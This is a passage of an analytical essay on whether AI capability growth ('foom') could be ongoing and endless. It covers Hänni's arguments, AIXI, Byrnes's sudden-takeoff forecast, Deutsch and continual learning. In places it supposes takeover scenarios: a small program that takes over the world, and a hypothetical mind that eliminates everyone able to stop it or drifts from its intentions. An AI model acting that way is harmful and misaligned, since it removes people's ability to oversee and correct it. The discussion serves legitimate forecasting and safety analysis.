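### How this foom differs from an ongoing one

The 2008 debate was mostly about whether one AI or one team could pull far ahead of everyone else. An ongoing foom can take place across a whole civilization. Suppose a laboratory finds a better way to reason about proteins and its rivals copy it within a week. The laboratory has lost its lead, which makes a local foom less likely, but many more people can now use the method and build on it. Hanson's argument about leaks is therefore a good objection to Yudkowsky's foom but not to Hänni's, because leaks are one of the main ways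 humanity as a whole gains new structures.

The two fooms also begin at different times. Yudkowsky places his in the future because the human brain is still a protected layer, and he considers the effect of science on it "comparatively shallow". In the June post, he invites anyone who disagrees to try teaching chimpanzees to test ideas by experiment. This shows that science needs a human brain, but not that the brain explains the difference between the first farmers and modern physicists, whose brains are nearly the same. Hänni can reasonably count whatever explains that difference as part of a foom.

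Hanson raised a similar point in a comment on *Recursion, Magic*. He wrote that many important innovations give people something new that they can deliberately change, and that each of these makes it easier to improve everything else. He asked why only changes to mental architecture should count as recursive. Another commenter described technology as an explosion that had been going on for billions of years, with superintelligent machines as its latest step. Yudkowsky's reply about reinvestment suggests that the disagreement was partly about degree. He accepted that writing and science had improved the search for new ideas, but thought the improvement was slight compared with what a self-rewriting AI could achieve.

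An ongoing foom also differs from the 2008 version in having no level of ability at which the story ends. UberTool plans to keep improving until it can take over the world, and the debate about AI had a similar endpoint. Once a system could defeat everyone else, whether it kept improving mattered little to the argument.

Yet Yudkowsky's account depends on a continuing supply of new structures. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he warns of an important difference between a self-improving AI and a reactor. Uranium atoms can keep splitting in the same way, but a programmer can't keep applying the same improvement to the same line of code, so "you've got to invent a new improvement each time". Newton couldn't have doubled the power of calculus by repeating whatever led him to it. The explosion Yudkowsky sketched in 2013 also moves from one kind of improvement to another. After the AI has used up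 the quick gains from software and extra hardware, it works out how proteins fold, uses proteins to build molecular machines, and then makes faster processors.

The last item on Yudkowsky's 2008 list, which he called "magic", makes the same assumption. Victorians asked about the future might have predicted flying machines or gigantic engines, but probably not nanotechnology. A mind smarter than ours would presumably surprise us at least as much as we would surprise the Victorians. Yudkowsky's argument requires such discoveries to continue only until the AI is far ahead, and he didn't claim that they would never run out. One commenter under *Recursion, Magic* thought that all insights eventually "bottom out" as Eurisko's did. Eurisko is weak evidence for that, because it started with far less understanding than a person has.

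## Whether thinking can ever be finished

Hänni's claim that the ongoing foom has no natural end rests on an argument about mathematics. Hänni spreads it over several notes, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Mathematics is an infinite endeavour, meaning that any progress people make in a finite time leaves it far from finished.
2. If an endeavour is infinite, so is the question of how to do it. So "how should one do mathematics?" is infinite.
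3. Thinking in general includes mathematical thinking and is very much like it. So "how should one think?" is infinite.
4. So one can always think much better, and getting better at thinking has no end.

### What makes an endeavour infinite

Hänni counts many problems as finite, including proving a typical conjecture, building a particular house and coming up with special relativity. He thinks the search for the fundamental laws of physics is probably finite too, but physics as a whole isn't, because physicists also invent things to study, such as lasers and electric circuits. Other endeavours he considers infinite include writing novels, being funny and cooking mushroom pies.

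Hänni pictures progress as collecting pieces, each with a weight that reflects its importance. Hänni counts progress as infinite only if the total weight of the pieces is infinite, so that whatever anyone has collected is a vanishing fraction of the whole. An endless supply of pieces doesn't guarantee this. If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the pieces never run out, but their total weight is only 1, and anyone who has the first ten has more than 99.9 percent of it.

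Even then, progress can become very slow. If the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total eventually passes any number you name. But someone who collected one piece a day would need about 34 years to reach a total of 10, and about 746,000 years to reach 20.

Hänni admits that he gives little justification for his claim that mathematics is infinite. Gödel's theorem guarantees that mathematicians will always have unsettled statements to work on, but most of those could be dull. Hänni makes the stronger claim that the theorems nobody has proved yet will always matter more, in total, than those already proved. He relies mainly on the sense, common among mathematicians, that far more remains to be understood than is understood now. He asks anyone who doesn't share that sense to think about mathematics in 1900.

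Answers often raise new questions, which supports the view that thinking can never be finished. For example, when mathematicians found that other geometries are as consistent as Euclid's, they gained those geometries to study. But new questions could still run out, even though they haven't so far.

Hänni also argues that mathematics, thinking and technology are either all infinite or all finite. Mathematical ideas turn up throughout technology, and a way of thinking is a kind of technology. Someone sure that inventors will never run out of useful things to invent should therefore expect the same of mathematicians. The argument won't persuade anyone who doubts that any of the three is infinite.

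### An endless task with a finite method

The step from an endeavour to the question of how to do it looks doubtful. The digits of pi never end, but a short method produces all of them. In 1706, John Machin calculated a hundred digits using the formula

π/4 = 4 arctan(1/5) − arctan(1/239)

together with the series arctan *x* = *x* − *x*³/3 + *x*⁵/5 − … Anyone patient enough could carry on in the same way forever. Mathematicians have since found much faster formulas, including one that yields about 14 more digits with each term. But nobody can print *n* digits in fewer than *n* steps, and the best known methods already come fairly close to that. The task is endless, yet the question of how to do it is nearly finished.

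Hänni gives a similar example, though he doesn't discuss pi. Someone wakes up every morning in a locked room and earns a point by pressing a button. There are always more presses to come than the person has made, but Hänni doesn't want to call this an infinite endeavour, so he considers two ways of excluding it.

One way to judge whether an activity is infinite is to measure how much novelty or challenge remains. Pressing a button over and over doesn't qualify, since it offers almost none. Computing pi is a less clear case, because each digit is a new fact but working it out doesn't take a new idea. If novelty means new ideas, computing pi is not infinite either, and the example doesn't undermine Hänni's argument.

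The other option is to require that no finite protocol, or fixed method, does the job well. This excludes pi, because Machin's method is a finite protocol. But it makes the step from an endeavour to its method true by definition, which Hänni admits is not "too exciting". The claim about mathematics also becomes harder to support. An endless supply of good theorems is no longer enough, because a fixed method might find them all at a reasonable rate.

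Hänni's better argument is that mathematicians use what they discover to do more mathematics. For example, they study vector spaces and also use them to prove theorems about other things. An endless variety of worthwhile mathematical objects would therefore bring an endless variety of ways to do mathematics. The digits of pi are also endless, but knowing the millionth doesn't help anyone calculate digits faster.

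Marcus Hutter, the computer scientist who devised AIXI, came surprisingly close to a fixed method that works for everything. The algorithm in his paper *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* searches through possible proofs for better programs while running the best one it has found. Apart from a fixed start-up time, it solves any well-defined problem in at most about five times as long as the fastest program whose correctness and speed can be proved.

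But as *2006* (2007), a survey of the history and prospects of AI, points out, the algorithm may need a huge amount of computation to get started. Like a program that tries every string of symbols, it has far too many candidates to search. On any problem of ordinary size, a mathematician would finish long before the algorithm found a good candidate. Nearly all the thinking happens in this start-up computation, which the theorem leaves out because it becomes negligible as the inputs get larger.

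Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves one of them there is another that is much faster. This seems to support Hänni, since one could always do much better on such a problem. But according to *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013), computer scientists widely believe that no natural problem is like this. So the search for better methods for a single natural problem probably does end, and Hänni's view depends on new problems continuing to arrive. He can accept this, since he already counts proving one particular theorem as finite.

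A result about prediction gives some support to the idea that thinking can never be finished. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg considers programs that guess the next bit of a sequence. For any such program, writing down the opposite of each guess produces a sequence that it always gets wrong. For example, a program that first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last bit will repeat fails at every step on 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A better program could learn this pattern and everything the first one could learn, but it would fail on another sequence. No program is the best, and Legg proves that a program able to learn every sequence up to a certain complexity must be about that complex itself.

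So there is no short, complete method even for prediction, and every program leaves room for a better one. But the better program might not be much better, because it might predict only one more odd sequence that nobody ever encounters.

### From mathematics to thinking

Hänni's second note, *infinitude spreads*, gives two more rules, one of which concerns reductions. If one endeavour is infinite, and solving a second would make the first easy to solve, then the second is infinite too. He uses this rule to argue that thinking in general is infinite because mathematical thinking is, since anyone who knew how to think about everything would know how to think about mathematics.

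The rule fails without a further condition. Hänni imagines an endeavour made up of tic-tac-toe and mathematics, each given half of the total importance. Finishing it would require finishing mathematics, but someone could get halfway in an afternoon by mastering tic-tac-toe. He therefore requires the reduction to be "faithful", which should rule out such easy progress. He isn't sure how to define "faithful", but says a central requirement is that the definition make the rule true.

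Thinking in general could be like that mixture, if most of what minds need to think about is fairly easy to master and mathematics is a difficult remainder that few of them need. Hänni replies that it would be bizarre if thinking were infinitely easier to improve than mathematical thinking, because the two are so similar. Hänni has a point, since someone planning a journey or judging a legal argument also considers cases, draws analogies and checks inferences. But the reply rests on a judgement about how alike the two are, and that judgement doesn't follow from the rule.

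The other rule is that anything that makes up a large part of an infinite endeavour is itself infinite. Hänni uses it to argue that if language will always be a large part of thinking, then working out how language should function is an infinite endeavour too. The word "always" matters, because calculating with printed tables of logarithms was once a large part of astronomy, but astronomers no longer need better ways to do it.

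Hänni concedes that learning by pure copying should be finite, though he adds that people are very bad even at copying, compared with what is possible. If any part of thinking is endless, then, it has to be discovery.

### How to measure what is left

Everything so far depends on how much weight each piece of progress gets. Hänni concedes that he hasn't specified these weights and asks to use the intuitive measure that mathematicians use when they call mathematics infinite.

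Ishual, a commenter on his essay, shows how much the choice matters with the example of a game made of an endless series of puzzles, each as novel as the last. The first puzzle is worth half a point, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on. The total novelty is infinite, but nobody can score more than one point. Solving a few puzzles is enough for a good score, but a player who wants to understand them all will never be close to finishing.

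Hänni also considers letting the weights change as people learn more, which is realistic because what looks important depends on what one already understands. But this risks making the claim trivial, since someone who loses interest in every crossword they can solve and moves on to harder ones will always have most of the crosswords they care about left to solve. Another commenter, Mateusz Bagiński, suggests that an endeavour is infinite partly because of the taste of whoever pursues it. If so, whether thinking can be finished depends partly on what the thinker cares about.

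Hänni can fall back on the weaker claim that thinking is "practically infinite", meaning that more of importance would remain after any progress that anyone could ever make in this universe. He thinks he could retreat further, to the claim that a thousand years of human research wouldn't come close to finishing it. In a reply to a comment, he gives a 93 percent probability to roughly this picture of thinking, and he would count it as right even if it held only for the next trillion years of thinking at the 2024 rate.

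### Hutter's optimum

The rival view is that there is a best possible way to think. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) starts with a world that contains only games of tic-tac-toe. Some tic-tac-toe strategies are perfect, and nobody in that world can be more intelligent than a player who follows one. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to examine every line of play to the end of the game, but this would take far too much computing. So players in a world of chess could keep getting closer to maximum intelligence without reaching it.

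Hutter suggests that the real world may be similar. He scores agents from 0 to 1 by the average reward they can expect across every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. AIXI gets the highest score. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter and Legg, calls AIXI the "endpoint" of the continuum of intelligence. No computer can run AIXI, so real systems can only approach it from below.

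On this view, too, thinking is never completely finished, but the view differs from Hänni's on how much remains. The weights in Hutter's score add up to no more than 1, so the improvements must eventually become tiny. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that, because rewards in the distant future count for almost nothing, an agent could score within 0.001 of the maximum by looking up AIXI's early choices in a finite table. By this measure there is a finite and nearly perfect answer to how one should think, although nobody has a practical way to fill in the table.

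Hutter himself is unsure that intelligence has a maximum. If an agent's score is *I*, one could report 1/(1 − *I*) instead. Scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 then become 10, 100 and 1,000, so progress towards a maximum looks like growth without limit. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, but he allows that a tiny advantage on it might decide which agents survive. He also thinks the real world could be rich enough for intelligence to be unbounded.

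The choice of programming language is a more serious problem. The score treats an environment as simple if a short program can simulate it, and the program's length depends on the language. Leike and Hutter construct languages in which AIXI starts out almost certain that departing from some arbitrary policy will bring zero reward forever. It then never tries anything else, as long as the policy yields a little reward. This AIXI can score close to the minimum when the score is calculated using another language. There is even a language in which doing nothing is almost optimal. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence. Hutter's score therefore doesn't settle the question that Hänni leaves open, because someone still has to choose the weights.

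AIXI also leaves out the process that interests Hänni, because it has unlimited computing power and so never needs a more efficient way to think. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that none of the worlds AIXI considers contains another AIXI, so it can't consider the true state of a world that does. Researchers have devised a version that avoids this problem. But that version also has unlimited computing power, and *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it unclear how such an agent would treat recursive self-improvement.

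Hänni answers that an ideal of this kind is a poor guide to how any real mind works. He grants that thinking can resemble something neat. For example, almost every clear mathematical proof has a counterpart in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. But those axioms fit on a page, and writing them down didn't finish mathematics. He expects thinking to resemble many more neat things as it develops, without any one of them being the formula behind it.

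Genewein and colleagues partly agree. They write that crude approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power to improve steadily, and that breakthroughs come from better ways of searching. If minds can approach the ideal only by finding one such improvement after another, then the search doesn't end just because an ideal exists. Hutter could still be right that later improvements will be worth less and less.

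### Thinking first and doing later

Hänni uses his argument against a common picture of the future, in which minds first work everything out and then put the results to use. They might then live in luxury, or fill the universe with whatever they had decided was best. One version begins with a "long reflection", in which humanity makes itself safe and then takes perhaps 100,000 years to settle questions of ethics before doing anything irreversible. In *thinking (ever better) will continue*, Hänni says it would be "profoundly weird" for history to go like this.

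Hänni thinks interesting problems, including practical ones, will probably never run out. He also objects to separating thinking from doing. People solve problems and learn skills partly because they enjoy it. He expects thinking to make up most of what the most advanced minds do and enjoy, so a later era of enjoyment would be full of thinking.

He doesn't expect ethics to be solved either. In *infinitude spreads*, he argues that a finished system of ethics would have to include an understanding of the world, and that nobody should make that understanding permanent. Any such system would start to go out of date as soon as people wrote it down.

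But people can act on an unfinished inquiry. Engineers built steam engines long before physicists worked out thermodynamics. A more modest long reflection could end when people understood enough to make a particular decision, and they could go on thinking afterwards. Ishual makes the related point that mathematics seems finite to someone who needs it to secure the future in a conflict, and infinite to someone with a secure future to enjoy. Hänni has a good case against an era of doing without thinking, but not against putting off some decisions until people have thought more.

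### How thinking could stop

Hänni's claim is about the natural course of a mind, and he accepts that something could interrupt it. An asteroid could kill every vertebrate, leaving too little time for serious thought to emerge again before Earth became uninhabitable. Self-replicating machines too simple to think could consume the planet and then move on to others. (He also sets aside limits such as the heat death of the universe.)

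A mind could also stop thinking because it had what it wanted. In *alignment is infinite*, which extends his argument to AI safety, Hänni imagines a being that wants most of the planets in the galaxy turned into diamond. It could launch simple probes to do this and eliminate everyone who could stop them, including itself, leaving no thinking to be done. He considers such values strange and unlikely. More ability helps with almost any project, and he expects many minds to have projects aimed directly at understanding more, as humanity already does.

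However, the usefulness of ability is a reason to keep improving only while the improvement is worth the effort. Someone who wants a bridge stops refining the design once it is good enough. Thinking can go on indefinitely only if some minds keep meeting new problems they care about. Many humans do, but an artificial mind might not. Hänni admits that his view depends on claims about values that could be wrong.

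Thinking could also slow down without stopping. Hänni finds it plausible that energy use or computing will grow in a burst and then much more slowly, perhaps with an eventual decline, and says something similar could happen to intelligence. He still guesses that the end is more than ten billion years of thinking away, at the 2024 rate. But he hasn't worked out the economics. If each improvement takes more effort than the last, minds might spend less and less of their effort on getting better at thinking. There would always be more to find, but they might prefer to do other things. That future would look a lot like the era of doing that Hänni rejects, even though thinking never ended.

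Hänni therefore hasn't shown that one can always think *much* better, which depends on how quickly the gains shrink and on what future minds care about. The objections don't refute a more modest conclusion, that no mind a computer could run would be the best possible, and nobody has identified a level, human or superhuman, at which learning to think better would naturally be complete. His fallback claim, that a thousand years of human research would leave most of the work undone, is also plausible. If true, it is enough to keep the foom going through any period that people now plan for.

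## Whether one fixed learning algorithm is enough

Even if there is always more to learn, the algorithm that does the learning might be small and unchanging. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, raised this objection in a comment under *An Advent of Thought*. He accepts that there are endless mathematical concepts to learn, endless strategies for thinking about them, and further strategies for choosing between those strategies. But he thinks a single learning algorithm, simple enough for people to understand, can find all of them. His evidence is that the genome already builds one into the human brain. He doubts that there is any mathematics people could never understand, except for mundane reasons such as having too few neurons to hold a very complicated idea all at once.

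If Byrnes is right, someone who wants to understand intelligence can study the learning algorithm and ignore the endless list of things it finds.

### Settings with no right value

Byrnes guessed that Hänni would reply that no learning algorithm is the best one. Byrnes agrees, but doesn't think it matters much. A learner that has seen A, then B, then C ten times in a row will expect C the next time it sees A and B. The algorithm's settings, called hyperparameters, determine whether it would already expect C after two times, and what it would expect if C had followed 72 times in a row and then failed to appear twice. The best settings depend on how regular the learner's surroundings are, how quickly they change and how much harm a mistake does. Byrnes says the same about how long to keep a memory, and how similar two situations must be before a learner reasons about one by analogy with the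 other.

A calculation shows why Byrnes isn't worried. Suppose a learner starts as if it had already seen C appear *m* times and fail to appear *m* times. After *n* real appearances in a row, it gives C a probability of (*n* + *m*)/(*n* + 2*m*). After two appearances, that is 75 percent with *m* = 1 but only 55 percent with *m* = 10. After a thousand, it is 99.9 and 99.0 percent, so the choice of *m* hardly matters. He compares this to Bayesian reasoning, where starting beliefs matter less as evidence comes in.

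The effects of some settings don't fade as evidence accumulates. After the 72 successes and two failures, a learner with *m* = 1 that remembers everything still gives C a 96 percent chance, but one that remembers only the last four occasions gives it 50 percent. More evidence won't close this gap, because the second learner keeps discarding old evidence. But Byrnes needs only a wide range of settings to work, not all of them.

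Byrnes also draws a comparison with AlphaZero, a game-playing program that became far better than any human even though nobody ever found its best settings. If the best settings had let it reach the same level after 20 million games against itself instead of 40 million, he says, that would have saved about 12 hours of training.

The example suits his argument because AlphaZero needed to reach a high level only once. If each gain speeds up the search for the next one, small differences between learners can grow. A learner that doubles its ability every year will be 1,024 times as capable after ten years, while one that takes two years to double will be 32 times as capable. That difference could decide which of two rivals wins, even though both become much more capable.

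### A sudden takeoff from a simple core

Byrnes based a forecast on the same idea in two posts from June 2025. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered yet and that large language models lack. His main evidence is the cortex, the outer part of the brain, which he regards as more or less one learning algorithm that starts out random. It has about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each. The design of the whole brain has to fit in a fairly small genome, and it changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet that design was enough for people to invent farming, computers and rockets, which have little to do with life on the African savannah.

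Byrnes thinks that most people underestimate what such an algorithm could do, and expects that nobody will need to adapt it to each new kind of work. Economists tend to expect that people will have to do this adapting, while many AI researchers expect AI to take it over. Similarly, a person trying the controls of a new kind of remote-controlled robot improves within a few hours, without anyone having to redesign their brain first.

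He therefore expects a very sudden takeoff. He guesses that once an algorithm of this kind does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take between zero and 30 more person-years of research. He puts the equivalent figure in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, at millions of person-years. He expects the transition to take two years at most, and thinks a single training run could complete it within a week. The training might need only one gaming graphics card.

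The difference comes from how the two kinds of AI learn. Language models acquire a great deal of human knowledge by imitating text, so they become useful long before they can go beyond that knowledge. Byrnes's algorithm would start from nothing, as AlphaZero did, and most of the difficulty would be in reaching human level. After that, its makers could add neurons, run it faster, or make copies that share what they learn. None of this requires recursive self-improvement. Byrnes expects AI to become good at AI research along the way, but he thinks that would only shorten an already short period.

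A commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* objected that language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, yet took many years of research. This objection is strong, because a short idea can still be very hard to get working. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes answered that language models improved through a long series of small steps mainly because they rely so heavily on data and computing power, and that a brain-like algorithm wouldn't rely on them as heavily. He also argues that a slow takeoff needs some ingredient that is slow to supply, and he can't think of one, though bottlenecks are hard to identify before anyone has designed the machine.

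Others ask why nobody has found the algorithm already, if it is so simple and valuable. Byrnes replied in 2025 that nobody had yet proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, despite a million-dollar prize, and that a proof can be elegant even if it takes a long time to find. He thought language models were unlikely to find the missing algorithm themselves, because he expected them to remain everyday research aids, like search engines.

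### Hänni's answer

Hänni had already discussed a similar objection in *general intelligence is not that definite*. He imagines a system that has a fixed structure and only fills in content. It might start from some axioms and use simple rules of deduction to mark more and more sentences as true or false, or it might have a built-in way of modelling the world and add new things to the model as it encounters them. Hänni thinks any such system will either get nowhere, even with as much computing power as would fit in the galaxy, or do impressive work by rebuilding its own ways of thinking. In the second case, someone who knows its fixed structure still doesn't understand how it works.

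Hänni doubts that a system could invent radically new mathematical objects but always think about them in the same way. To get far with a new object, one has to think in terms of it, so a system that can invent good objects already has a way to change how it thinks. He also expects that a system built from the written-down habits of human scientists would be "an enfeebled shadow of human thought" if it couldn't go on to look for better habits. He isn't sure that this holds for every possible system. He says only that it would be very difficult for a neat, well-understood system to prove Fermat's Last Theorem using no more computing power than fits in the galaxy.

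One of his puzzles shows how much people can build on a fixed base. A four-dimensional cube hangs from one corner, and the puzzle is to find the solid you get by slicing it horizontally through the middle. Hardly anyone can picture this, but it isn't hard to work out. Each corner can be written as four numbers, each either 1 or −1, with their sum as the corner's height. Six corners are at height 0, those with two 1s and two −1s. Moving along an edge changes one number and so changes the height by 2, so no edge crosses the middle except at a corner. The slice therefore has exactly six corners. They form three opposite pairs, and the lines joining the two corners in each pair meet at right angles, so the solid is a regular octahedron.

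Byrnes could correctly say that an ordinary human brain invented coordinates and solved the puzzle. Hänni could reply, also correctly, that someone who knew the brain's learning algorithm perfectly but had never heard of coordinates would have no idea how people solve it.

Hänni and Byrnes agree about a lot. Hänni is "pretty sure" there is a 1,000-line program which, on a 2024 laptop with internet access, would start a process that fairly quickly took over the world. That is at least as dramatic as anything Byrnes claims for his algorithm. Byrnes, in turn, thinks a mind can keep changing while its learning algorithm stays fixed. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he expects a brain-like AI to keep changing its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, as it figures things out. Each discovery would build on earlier ones, so that "it becomes a different AGI as you run it", and even if it had good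 intentions at one point, it might not keep them.

Byrnes and Hänni disagree mostly about what counts as understanding. Byrnes wants to explain why the learning algorithm works, the way natural selection explains why animals suit their surroundings. Hänni wants to know how the resulting mind thinks and what it will do later. You can explain natural selection in a few sentences without explaining how a kidney works. An explanation like Byrnes's might be enough to judge whether a program could become superhuman, but you would need much more of what Hänni is asking for to judge whether to trust it afterwards.

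Byrnes and Hänni may still disagree about how much of a mind's later progress comes from the algorithm and how much from what it has already found. Comparing people with chimpanzees favours Byrnes, while Hänni's view fits better with the difference between modern mathematicians and the first farmers. An ongoing foom requires people or machines to keep finding better ways to think, which Byrnes accepts they can do, but it doesn't require every layer of the mind to change.

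### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch also thinks that progress can be endless without a new kind of mind. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any mind could.

Deutsch thinks universality tends to arrive in a jump. Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers get larger, but ten digits and place value can represent every whole number. Computers made a similar jump. With enough time and memory, one general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that another can. Deutsch believes people have made this jump in their ability to explain things, so no higher kind of mind is possible. An AI could think faster and remember more, but people could use computers to make up the difference. He argues that if something remained that people could never understand even then, the world would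 not be explicable, and he sees little difference between that claim and belief in the supernatural.

Deutsch still expects knowledge to grow forever, since solving a problem reveals new ones. He and Hänni therefore agree that the process has no end, but Deutsch gives general intelligence a definite threshold and Hänni doubts there is a principled one. Universality is a better candidate for that threshold than writing or algebra, because it doesn't involve picking one invention out of a long series.

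Deutsch's argument leaves out speed. A person with enough paper could work through a superintelligent program one step at a time without understanding any of its ideas. Deutsch would reasonably say that copying steps isn't explaining, and that the person could learn the ideas instead. But if that took a million years, the person could not learn them in practice. A machine that understood them in an afternoon might not be a higher kind of mind in Deutsch's sense, but the distinction between a higher mind and a faster one would hardly matter to the people living alongside it.

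In his account of history, Deutsch also gives a lot of weight to what people learn. He argues that people were capable of rapid progress for most of their existence but that their societies suppressed new ideas, and that progress took off only when a tradition of criticism survived. Such a tradition is a very powerful thinking-structure. Deutsch also holds that people don't understand intelligence until they can program it. Hänni could accept that and add that people might program it without understanding it, much as engineers can train a neural network without knowing how it works inside.

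### Learning that is itself learned

If a mind keeps rebuilding how it thinks, it may be hard to stop it from improving without stopping the mind altogether. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher whom Hänni names as one of his main influences, argues this in *A strong mind continues its trajectory of creativity* (2023). A mind that understands far more than anyone around it can't have copied that understanding from them, so it must have some way of creating it. Benson-Tilsen suspects that this creative process is hard to separate from the mind's ordinary work.

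One of his reasons is that using an idea and inventing one are often the same activity. Chess players learn to bring their pieces into play early. But in a particular position, the best move might block a player's own bishop because it stops the opponent's plan. Working out what the advice means in that position takes some of the same effort as having a new idea.

Early writing is a larger example. When scribes needed to record a word that had no symbol, they might combine a symbol for its general meaning with another for its first sound. Over time these small solutions added up to new scripts, and Benson-Tilsen sees no clear point at which the scribes stopped using old symbols and began inventing new ones.

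His other main reason is that a strong mind would learn how to learn. Engineers would set up the training, but the mind would develop its own ways of finding things out, and those would keep working after the training stopped. Similarly, evolution produced the human brain, but scientists would go on making discoveries even if genetic evolution stopped tomorrow. People can suppress creativity with sedatives or punishment, but only haphazardly.

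Benson-Tilsen accepted that none of this applied to the AI of 2023. Its makers could stop adjusting a network, which would then behave as a fixed function. Nearly all of the network's creativity came from training rather than from running the finished system.

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of intelligent agents, objected to this. Benson-Tilsen had admitted that a mind could do creative work and then forget it, but called this "a delicate, probably unnatural carving". Demski replied that neural networks seemed to do it all the time, since they do a lot of reasoning and save almost none of it. The arrangement couldn't be very delicate if ordinary engineering had produced it. He also compared freezing a network to freezing human evolution. People would stay about as smart as they are, but that wouldn't mean they could never become much smarter.

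Benson-Tilsen answered that people using language do something important that a language model doesn't, even when the model performs the same task well. He agreed that freezing evolution was a good comparison. A person keeps learning how to figure things out, and it is hard to have them figure things out without also getting better at it. He wrote that if training ever produced a network with the same ability, pausing the training would not switch that ability off, but he would be surprised if the architectures he knew of got that far.

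Demski is right about what happens between tasks. A company can run a very capable model, delete everything it worked out and start again the next day from the same weights. Benson-Tilsen's argument is stronger for a single long task. A model that works on a proof for days has to build on its earlier steps, and it would never finish if its operators kept deleting them. Whether the model's improvement lasts depends on what the operators let it keep.

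### Frozen models with notes

Operators have begun to let AI systems keep more of what they learn. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes the usual arrangement, in which a company trains, tests and releases a model that doesn't learn from its users. A model can pick things up during a conversation, but *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that it loses them when the conversation ends. Researchers use the term "continual learning" for the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills after release.

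The simplest approach is to leave the model's weights unchanged and give it an external memory. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), researchers did this with agents, meaning models that carry out tasks by themselves. The agents recorded whether their work had succeeded and any corrections they received. With this memory, Mistral Large succeeded on its first attempt 2.6 times as often as with a fixed set of documents to consult. Claude Sonnet 5 also improved. The agents solved 22 of 84 tasks they had previously failed.

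A notebook can also make an agent worse. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) warns that a rule an agent learned while repairing one kind of programming error may turn up later in its instructions for an unrelated task. Models also differ in how sensibly they use notes, though newer ones are getting better at it. When *Prosaic Continual Learning* tested two models with an irrelevant note about an apple, Claude ignored it, while Kimi K2.5 always found a way to mention it.

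This kind of improvement is easy to switch off. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for running language models safely, recommends external memory partly because operators can correct or delete an item without retraining the model. That counts against Benson-Tilsen, at least for present systems. But deleting the notes also loses whatever the agent gained from them, so companies will have a reason to leave the memory on. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay predicted that long-term memory would be a natural improvement to language models.

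Byrnes doesn't count a notebook as "real" continual learning. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), he writes that no set of notes could replace the twenty years in which a 15-year-old grows into a world expert. He proposes an experiment in which a language model is trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given a linear algebra textbook to consult. He predicts that the model would fail to extend the subject. The model computes each word, or piece of a word, in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Later ideas in the textbook depend on earlier ones, so he thinks understanding them takes more steps in sequence than one pass allows. Any notes the model wrote would be more text it couldn't understand. A human student would do better, because studying changes the student's brain.

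One commenter replied that a model can choose what to write. It could put a new idea into words that suit its own early layers, check whether the explanation helped, and build the next idea on that. Training could reward it for doing this well. Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes described it in March 2026. One of his arguments for his prediction was that language models hadn't yet come up with useful new ways to frame mathematical problems. A model that did so could still fail to develop a whole new field over many years, and developing a field is closer to what Byrnes has in mind.

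The alternative is to let a released model change its weights. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said continual learning might be less difficult than it seems, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. By October 2026, though, *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) still described released agents as largely static. One obstacle is that a network often loses old abilities when it learns new ones. Researchers also need to tell whether a model has really absorbed a new fact. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* (2026) introduces ImprintBench, which tests whether a system can combine the fact with what it already knew, drop beliefs the fact has made outdated, and recognize what it still doesn't know.

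## The mathematics of growth without an end

A system that never stops learning may still gain less and less from what it learns. Whether that counts against endless growth depends on what someone means by the phrase. Writers often run together four different claims:

1. Discovery never stops, so there is always something better to find.
2. Capability has no upper bound, so it eventually passes any level you name.
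3. Growth accelerates, so capability rises by a larger percentage each year than it did the year before.
4. Growth reaches infinity by a fixed date.

A foom with no natural end needs discovery to continue. Hänni's claim that thinking is an infinite endeavour also needs something like an absence of upper bounds, because in his account the total importance of what there is to find must be infinite. His account does not require growth to accelerate, let alone reach infinity.

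The first claim doesn't imply the second, because endless gains can add up to a finite total, even if they shrink more slowly than by half each time. If a system gains 1/*n*² in year *n*, its total never passes π²/6, about 1.64, and it reaches 94 percent of that after ten years.

### Accelerating without reaching infinity

Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works out what separates growth that merely accelerates from growth that reaches infinity. Ord, who works at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, begins with an equation that economists often use for feedback:

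d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

Here *A* is the capability of an AI system, d*A*/d*t* is how fast it rises, and *k* is a constant. The exponent *r* describes how much a more capable AI speeds up progress. If *r* is 0, progress continues at the same speed however capable the AI becomes. If *r* is 1, doubling *A* doubles the speed, and if *r* is 2, doubling *A* quadruples it.

Suppose *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 1. By time 10, *A* is about 4.6 if *r* is −1, 11 if *r* is 0, 36 if *r* is 1/2, and 22,000 if *r* is 1, which gives ordinary exponential growth. In all four cases *A* eventually passes every level, even when *r* is −1 and each gain makes the next one slower. But if *r* is 1.1, *A* goes to infinity at time 10, and if *r* is 2, at time 1.

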